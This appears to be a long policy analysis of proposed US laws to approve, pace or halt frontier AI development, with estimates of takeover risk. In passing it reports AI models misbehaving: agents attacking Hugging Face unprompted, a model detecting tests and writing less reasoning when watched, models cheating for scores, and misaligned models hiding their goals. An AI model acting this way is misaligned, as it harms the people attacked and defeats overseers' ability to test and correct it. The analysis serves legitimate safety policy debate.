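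Waiting times have varied. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later and 16 days after the rules took effect. According to Reuters, the authorities approved more than 40 models in the first six months. An employee of one AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year (about 20 a month), and 346 by the end of March 2025.

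China's example shows that a government can set up an approval system quickly, handle hundreds of services and make large companies wait for permission. It provides little evidence about whether officials can recognise a catastrophic danger. A company can ask its model 1,000 questions in an afternoon, and officials can check a sample of the answers. Specialists need much longer to find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack or escape from a test environment. The Chinese system also exempts research and internal use, so it would not have applied to an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

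### What a regulator can test

An approval rule can enforce only what its examiners can measure. If a law forbids models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and no test can reliably separate those models from safe ones, officials must either approve nearly everything or refuse models on suspicion and risk losing in court.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the severe-risk evaluations, audits and comparable reports in a proposed federal framework all depended on methods that did not exist yet. It described the proposal as a list of obligations that really had to be met in sequence, with prerequisites left unstated. MONITOR has the same problem, since a regulator cannot fairly refuse approval until someone has developed the test.

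The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with a small budget. In March 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people for a year and leave nothing for computing. The same $10 million would have paid for model access for 25 investigations like METR's into the Hugging Face attack, but no salaries.

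CAISI also has a weak position in government. Industry sources told *The New York Times* that the administration had "sidelined" it, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Hatheway adds that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A regulator would have to compete with those companies' salaries.

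Some bills would improve this. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the Great American AI Act, FRONTIER's predecessor, included $300 million for the effort. Even over three years, that would be ten times the 2024 amount each year. A separate bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of passage. FRONTIER's July text was less carefully drafted, and created the office that would run most of the law in a single line of its definitions section.

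Private testers could do part of the work, as MONITOR and FRONTIER assume. Gottheimer objects that these testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about the most sensitive tests, since some evidence about cyberweapons is classified. For other dangers, a regulator could copy drug approval, in which the company pays for the trials and the agency sets the conditions and checks the results. The regulator would need fewer testers of its own, but still enough to repeat some tests and notice when a company has left something out.

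Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Under SAFE, evaluators would examine models before internal use, so they would handle some of the least understood systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan by Representative Pramila Jayapal that would require high-risk systems to be proven safe in isolated government facilities. Fees from AI companies would fund the authority that manages the testing. Isolation would reduce the risk of another escape, but the government would have to build the facilities before the approval rule could start.

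## Limits on the speed of development, and a full halt

A rule that requires approval before release would not stop a developer from using an unreleased, dangerous model to design a stronger one. Some proposals therefore regulate development itself, with a speed limit or a full halt. Neither would have to affect existing products. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

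The idea has support inside the industry. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the letter, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Such a limit would stop progress from accelerating out of control, and ordinary users might never notice it.

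### What officials could limit

Training compute is the easiest quantity to check, because an inspector can roughly verify a company's figure by multiplying the number of chips it used by their speed and the time they ran. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and 100,000 chips take about 12 days. A speed limit based on compute could let the largest permitted training run grow by, say, 50% a year.

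Companies could get around such a cap by using compute more efficiently. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. Developers can also make some models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem, which does not add to the training compute. A company might also split one large training run across many small clusters that inspectors do not monitor.

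A limit on measured capability would address people's worries more directly. Officials could, for example, forbid a company to build a model that beats its predecessor by more than a set margin on tests of hacking or scientific skill. But the company would learn the score only after training, when the model already existed. It would also have a reason to score low, whereas companies now compete for high scores. The models may distort the results too, since Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz preferred a speed limit to a pause but had "no idea" how to measure the speed.

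A third kind of limit would cap the share of AI research that AI does, which bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. Suppose people must do 20% of the work on a new model, and AI does the other 80% instantly. The project still takes a fifth of the original time, so research can become at most five times faster. A human share of 10% would allow a tenfold speed-up, and 1% a hundredfold one. When the human share is low, a small error in measuring it would therefore greatly change the possible speed-up.

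The share is hard to measure. A company can count the lines of code that AI wrote, but a researcher who approves 1,000 lines without reading them has contributed very little. METR measured the effect on speed instead. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR compared recent results on well-specified tasks with those from March 2024 to October 2025, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A regulator could use this method too, but would detect the acceleration only after it had happened.

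### Amodei's two essays

The best-known plan for a speed limit appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), written by the head of a company that the plan would restrict. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of agents attacked targets without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

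He thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own and researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models do show what can go wrong. An extra year or two before models become critically dangerous, if developers spent it on safety research, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

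1. Embedded evaluators. They check whether each frontier company keeps its safety commitments, during training as well as afterwards.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

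Amodei wanted companies to set standards together without waiting for legislation. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time", he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

By the end of November he was proposing a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for it, which Common Dreams summarises:

1. Risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or starts using it internally.
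2. Independent testing and audits, with government authority to block a model that fails.
3. Embedded evaluators in every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances the frontier further.

The fifth principle avoids having to measure speed because it ties progress to meeting safety thresholds. A company that met the thresholds quickly could move on quickly. But somebody would have to define them, and safety tests are no more mature than capability tests.

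The fourth principle is easier to apply, and Anthropic has started using a weaker version of it. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and may lengthen the wait, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

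A waiting period delays a company by less than the length of the wait, because the company can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research s times faster than the old one does, the delay is the waiting period multiplied by (1 − 1/s), as long as the project outlasts the wait. The table shows how many days each wait would add to the development of the next model.

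| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has the most effect when a new model is much better at research than the last one, the case Amodei fears. Even then, a 90-day wait delays a company by less than three months per model. Anthropic's own rule would add about a week if its new model doubled the speed of research.

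### Objections, and Anthropic's interests

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, considers these waits too short. Common Dreams reports that he told TechCrunch nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table supports his claim. But the plan may be meant to allow this acceleration, since Ball wants much faster progress than today's. Yoon and Ball seem to disagree about how much acceleration is safe.

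Mowshowitz, reviewing the second essay, supports most of the principles but doubts that anyone could enforce them as written. A company could write a risk assessment that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. A testing requirement has the same weakness, because the big developers already test their models and the requirement does not settle what happens after a bad result. He also thinks the companies have not given evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

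Mowshowitz also finds the case against a pause weak. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz could find no explanation for that last belief. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. This is a fair question because an international halt with working inspections would answer Amodei's first objection, so his position would depend on the other two.

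Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The objection applies to every approval system, but only partly to a waiting period, because officials can enforce a 60-day wait without judging the model.

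Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had already taken the September essay for marketing ahead of the listing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining. Three new Claude models came out between September and the listing. The company had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

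A speed limit for all developers would also benefit the leading company, because its competitors would find it harder to overtake. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This benefit doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a rule that hurt only the most careful company would be worse. But it is a reason for outsiders to check the details, especially the exemption in Anthropic's 14-day rule for alignment, security and safety research. The company decides which projects qualify, and research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable. METR's staff inside Anthropic could check those decisions if the company let them see the project lists.

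Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better argument than its share price does. Its leaked AEGIS draft contained no speed limit. In October, Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concluded that the company feared rules against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to restrain everyone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was milder at the time, and thought weak emergency powers might make some sense if one did not trust the President to use them fairly. By the end of November he was saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and proposed writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. A draft with several of the same elements appeared in Congress that week.

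### The growth clause in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would allow CAISI, the government's testing body, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", which could include training compute. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

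The choice between capabilities and inputs is useful because CAISI could start with compute, which it can count, and add limits on capability when the tests improve. But as Hashim and colleagues quote the clause, companies would "specify" the bounds they must follow. Unless CAISI could reject a generous bound, a company could choose a limit it never expected to reach.

The clause also permits CAISI to act but does not require it to. An administration that opposed slowing down could leave the power unused, and Alberto reports that President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The growth limits would probably be among the measures that start 18 months after the law passes, so even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, companies could have built AI at any speed until the middle of 2028.

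### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it.

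The ban bill would make companies wait until the regulator is ready, whereas the SAFE draft lets them continue development in the meantime. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to want the department staffed quickly, but the pause could also be very long. The European AI Office still had no head for its safety unit the year after it opened, and an American department would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

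The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe superintelligence in slightly different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Today's best models might arguably fit the summary's wording. Both descriptions also cover AI that could overthrow the government or disempower humanity. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

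The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor" traits would have a more immediate effect. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the ban on deployment covers use inside a company. One trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that today's models can do both. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models already in use. The ban on possession could also apply to anyone who had downloaded an open model with one of the traits. Reason says the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

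People who want to stop recursive self-improvement partly intend this breadth, since a ban that waited for superintelligence would come too late. But officials would need to decide how much help with research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, and METR's estimate of a doubling shows how debatable that is. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it.

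### The halt regime of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, led by Aaron Scher, proposed a more detailed way to stop development. Barnett, also at the institute, describes its central rule as a ban on training above a compute threshold. People could keep using existing models, because the researchers assume that none is catastrophically dangerous yet. Writing the rule is the easy part, since laws in Europe and America already define compute thresholds, though those laws impose duties on training above the thresholds rather than forbidding it.

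To enforce the threshold, governments would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Relatively few large data centres already hold most of the world's AI computing power, so the move would cause limited disruption and inspectors could start there. The remaining chips would take far longer to find, because smugglers leave no formal records, some chips are in military facilities, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

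Somebody must then check what the chips in those data centres are doing. Ideally, monitoring equipment would distinguish training a model from running one, without exposing company or military secrets, and would show if anyone had tampered with it. It would also have to allow small or narrow training runs. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but rival governments would have to trust that a determined cheat could not get around them. Barnett suggests two cruder options for governments without that trust. They could show each other everything that runs on their chips, or switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it.

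Tracking new chips looks much easier than finding old ones. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of advanced memory and chip-making machines. Officials could record chips as they leave the factory and allow deliveries only to monitored data centres. A secret competitor to these factories is unlikely in the near term, since new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

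The regime also restricts research that would make the threshold ineffective, such as better training algorithms or ways of training one model across many distant clusters. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need some restriction of this kind. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so officials could interview them regularly about their work, and a country might struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to take part. The approach would largely fail if AI systems could do the research themselves, because interviewing people would then reveal little.

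Finally, each country has to convince its rivals that it is complying, so inspectors would need some access to military data centres and classified research. Even a government with no secret programme might refuse. By late 2026, the United States and China had got no further than talks and an incident hotline, so inspections would be a very large step.

### What could start within weeks

The AI Futures Project wrote on its blog that the US government could already require American companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", though preparation would make it more effective and cheaper. A reader replied that no law allows this and that passing one would take too long for the timelines under discussion.

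The project's claim is technically plausible. A handful of companies train the leading American models, they know how much compute each run uses, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators working inside them. The main obstacle is legal. The export controls of June 2026 restricted who could use two models but didn't stop the company from using them internally, and President Biden's 2023 order required reports but set no limits. A lasting, binding speed limit would probably need a new statute.

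The estimates below assume that governments already have the legal authority. They are rough, because no government has tried most of these measures.

| Measure | What already exists | What is missing | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period at Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators inside both companies | An agreed line between capability and safety research | Weeks |
| Cap on the largest American training runs | Companies' own compute records | Inspectors with access to the records | Weeks to months |
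| Register of large chip clusters | Biden's 2023 order, which set up reporting in 90 days | Staff to check the entries | About three months |
| Tracking of new chips | Very few factories | Agreement from the countries where they stand | Months to a year or more |
| Bounds on capability growth | Separate tests of particular skills | A common scale that companies cannot manipulate | 18 months or more |
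| Finding chips already sold, including smuggled ones | Large data centres that are easy to find | Records of the rest | Years |
| Chip monitoring that rival countries trust | Research proposals | Equipment that resists tampering | Years |
| Internationally verified limits on research | A small group of leading researchers | Access to classified programmes | Years |

The measures at the top of the table are domestic and depend on cooperation from a few large companies. They would do little to restrain a developer that hid its work, or another country. The measures at the bottom require rival governments to trust each other's evidence, even though each has a reason to fake it.

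Governments could still impose a halt at the largest known sites before trusted monitoring exists by switching off the chips under inspection, which might take only weeks to arrange. But customers would lose the existing models that run on the same chips, so political support might not last long. Monitoring that could distinguish training from ordinary use would let those services continue, and governments would need to start developing it years before they wanted a halt.

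## What safety work each level of government support makes possible

Most safety work happens inside AI companies, so a law can influence it mainly by changing how long a developer can spend on safety without falling behind competitors. A company loses much less by waiting if a rule makes all its competitors wait too.

Rodriguez reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

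### Greenblatt's four plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked what developers could do about misalignment at different levels of political will. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Greenblatt's risk estimates are for the worst outcome, in which such systems permanently take control from people.

Under Plan A, which needs the most government support, governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race, and they spread the most dangerous stretch of AI progress over about ten years. Developers could then do basic research, and stop and start again if something went wrong. Under Plan B, the US government makes American companies' lead one of its top security priorities, which gives the companies one to three years to work on misalignment.

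Plan C does not depend on government. The leading company is a few months (at most nine) ahead of less careful rivals and spends much of that lead on safety. Under Plan D, the company's leaders do not take safety very seriously in practice, but 10 to 30 employees do, and those employees get about 3% of its computing power. They can build safeguards that take few resources and collect evidence of misbehaviour, but they cannot hold back a model.

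In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a policy scenario whose six authors include Greenblatt. It labels its plans with similar letters but defines some of them differently. Its Plan B, for example, relies on sabotaging China's AI programme. Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out, and Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports his figures. The last column of the table shows the chance of a takeover under each plan, calculated from Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding one.

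| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Extra time for safety, according to Greenblatt | Takeover risk, Greenblatt (2025) | Takeover risk, Lifland (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rival governments, by agreement | About 10 years | 7% | 28% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 13% | 50% |
| C | The leading company | A few months | 20% | 60% |
| D | A few employees | Almost none | 45% | 75% |

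Lifland also describes a Plan C+, in which domestic regulation slows American companies, and gives it a 55% risk. Plan C+ is the closest match for the approval rules and speed limits now before Congress. The voluntary commitments and disclosure laws of 2026 leave developers in Plan C or D because they do not make any competitor wait.

Greenblatt and Lifland both estimate that moving from Plan D to Plan C reduces risk substantially. Greenblatt estimates that this step lowers risk by 25 points and adds a few months of delay, while moving from Plan B to Plan A lowers it by only six points and adds at least seven years. Lifland estimates that risk falls by 15 points between Plans D and C, while the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that could take over lengthens by five weeks, from about a year to 1.1 years.

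Five weeks alone can hardly achieve that. A company that gives up part of its lead for safety probably also puts more people and chips to work on it, and acts on what they find. *AI 2040* assumes about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A, which is 5,000 times as much work in six times as much time. A law that imposed a wait without enlarging the safety team would probably achieve much less than the table suggests.

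The exact percentages are not very reliable. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Greenblatt's estimates for Plans C and D were the same in 2026 as in 2025, but two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, put the risk under Plan C at roughly 70%, while he puts it at 20%. All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely path.

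In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader also objected to Plan A itself, arguing that limits on giant data centres would not stop researchers from discovering and publishing an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The reader wanted restrictions on sharing such research. An author replied that these would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if the political will appeared.

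According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so domestic rules could provide a year or so of extra time at most. Anthropic thinks a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 may be possible if the United States stops companies from evading export controls and copying American models. An international agreement could provide years, and perhaps decades.

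### Testing a model before release

Testing takes the least time of the main safety measures, and companies have cut that time sharply. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for later models. OpenAI said automated tools let it keep safety a priority.

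Automation speeds up simple question-and-answer tests. But in the online proposal *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that problems with swarms of agents, long tasks and memory are hard to bring out in short tests. The author suggests a legal minimum testing period before internal deployment, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The period would begin when the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, so the company could not test one version and use another.

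The testing window has to leave time for repairs and retesting. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If evaluators spend the first half of a 30-day window finding a fault and engineers spend the second half fixing it, nobody has time to check the repair.

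A legal minimum for testing would help most with the temptation to stop tests early. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (late 2024), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that without "hard constraints" a company can easily persuade itself that it has to cut tests a little short to stay competitive.

But more days will not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. When evaluators told one of OpenAI's Astra models that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less reasoning, Rodriguez reports. The evaluators told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Another month of the same tests might have left them just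 as unsure. They needed a better method, and developing one takes research with no predictable end date.

### Protecting the weights from theft

A developer can use a lead over its competitors for safety work only as long as the lead lasts. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, it gets the model without the developer's safeguards or legal obligations.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on what it would take to prevent the theft of AI models. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels. A system at the first level can resist amateurs. The third is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, and the fifth is for systems that are priority targets of a nation state. The best current practice at frontier companies does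 not reach the fifth level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Reaching Security Level 5 will take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed set of requirements, has a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version, issued in March, concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies must plan these furthest ahead. A data centre designed without the right physical protection may need rebuilding. Governments can't shorten that work much by decree, but they could help with money and expertise. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national programme for this.

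None of the leads in Plan C would be long enough for this security work, and only the longer ones in Plan B would be. But engineers can start before they have a more capable model, so they can do years of the work during ordinary development. Suppose a company is on track to reach the fifth security level in early 2029 but will train a model worth stealing in early 2028. A one-year slowdown would close that gap, but it would achieve little if the company had not already started the security work.

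The AI Futures Project similarly argues that American companies are so far from this level of protection that China might obtain a superhuman model soon after they built it. Slowing down while hurrying to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead over China than racing would.

Protecting the weights is not enough to keep a lead, though. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind the models, such as better training techniques. This know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. The strictest protections would limit whom researchers may talk to, which would probably slow safety research too.

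### Alignment and interpretability research

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings, partly to find out whether it has other goals. Nobody can say how long either kind of research will take, because the methods needed may not exist yet.

Anthropic has described a routine on its alignment blog in which researchers audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They repeat this until the model is well aligned "as best we can tell", or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change plans. Each round takes time, so a company with a few months can do fewer rounds than one with a few years.

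Some researchers think this kind of repetition will be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. If they are right, extra years would add little safety.

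In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains why he disagrees. A capable, misaligned model might notice that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to, so repeated testing would not reveal the misalignment. Developers will probably also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training runs, and safe training methods may be slower. He thinks a few months is probably too short, and that even a decade probably would not be enough for human researchers working alone. With large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers to help, he finds a few years plausible.

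The evidence from 2026 favours Kokotajlo's view of hidden failures. In his lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Rewinding and retrying could make this worse if each round also teaches the model what the auditors look for.

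### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because researchers can now learn a lot from models that misbehave.

The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative example in which the final stage of development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of takeover. It suggests that good regulation might cut that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. As well as a delay, the example assumes that independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its risk, and that companies exceeding a limit would have to change course.

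The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. The project prefers to have it late, when models are more dangerous and can do much of the safety research. A fixed cap on research computing adds most of the time earlier, when models are weaker. Christiano would probably slow development now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management needed to slow it later. These views are compatible if companies use the early months for work that does not need better models, such as securing data centres, and save the rest of their lead for alignment.

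The time could be wasted partly because nobody has agreed when a developer has done enough. The standard "as best we can tell" doesn't specify when a company must stop or may continue. After a year without an obvious disaster, its managers could reasonably call the model safe, while a critic could just as reasonably say that nothing had changed. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company's estimated risk of causing an irreversible takeover to roughly 1% a month on average, or about 3% a month in total for three frontier companies. The American aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aviation engineers can base that figure on a long record of flights, but a takeover would happen only once, so assessors would depend mostly on judgement.

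Another objection is that safety researchers cannot prepare for systems that do not exist yet. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers found metal fatigue, required inspections, and moved on to the next problem without developing a grand theory of crashes. He expects that researchers given a period for alignment work would find nothing deep without contact with the systems in question.

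Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answers with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker. Decker behaves well because the demons are stronger, and they conclude that they can safely give him and millions of copies of him superhuman strength. Good behaviour from a weak system may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave when it is strong.

Decker has a good point about contact with real systems, but it supports slow progress rather than racing. *AI 2040* partly agrees with him. It prefers slow scaling to an indefinite halt because researchers would have less to work with while capabilities stood still, and it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. The comparison with aviation fails in one respect, because a plane crash is obvious but a misaligned model might pass every inspection.

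Regulation could also take up some of the extra time it gives safety researchers. If reports and audits use a fifth of their time, they need 15 months to do 12 months of research, so a three-month delay only makes up for the paperwork. Some of that paperwork is useful, because writing a risk assessment can force a team to look for problems. But assessments reward companies for keeping near-term risk low, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies may neglect research that helps only in the long run.

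A company could also spend the delay making its next model more capable. The AI Futures Project would limit this by regulating how companies use their computing power. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% to build better models. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25%. If it used that share to improve its models, it would be paying for research that its competitors could use for free.

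This is a clever solution, but a company may not want to test its newest methods in experiments it must publish, so the safety work could end up studying outdated systems. The project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise it only if the rule seems to advance safety without speeding up capabilities too much. It recommends that companies and the government begin trials now.

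Some experts who support a pause do not want companies to use it for alignment research. In Shapira's interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, the AI governance researcher Stephen Casper says he would halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He worries less about rogue AI than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful systems. He thinks the extra time would be worth having mainly if governments used it to limit those companies' power.

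## Rival countries, and disputes between federal and state law

A national rule binds only companies the government can reach. Developers may respond to a strict rule by keeping products out of the country or training their models elsewhere. If the rule slows them down, foreign competitors may overtake them. How much time a law can give safety researchers therefore depends partly on what other countries do.

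### The race argument

Someone who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous can still oppose slowing down alone. Suppose the United States delays its developers by two years while Chinese developers are one year behind. After the first year, the most capable models are Chinese, and American rules don't apply to them. A dangerous model then appears one year later than it would have without the slowdown, and the second year of delay doesn't postpone it any further. The United States has also given up models it could have used to defend itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this last point in November, when he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

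Amodei wants a slowdown, but he accepted in September that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

The argument is much stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but hardly delays a model. A 60-day government review delays a release, though the company can usually keep working on its next model. A speed limit uses up the lead directly. For example, if a 90-day wait before internal use set progress back 45 days per model, it would use up a lead of six and a half months after roughly four models. A unilateral halt would use up the same lead in six and a half months.

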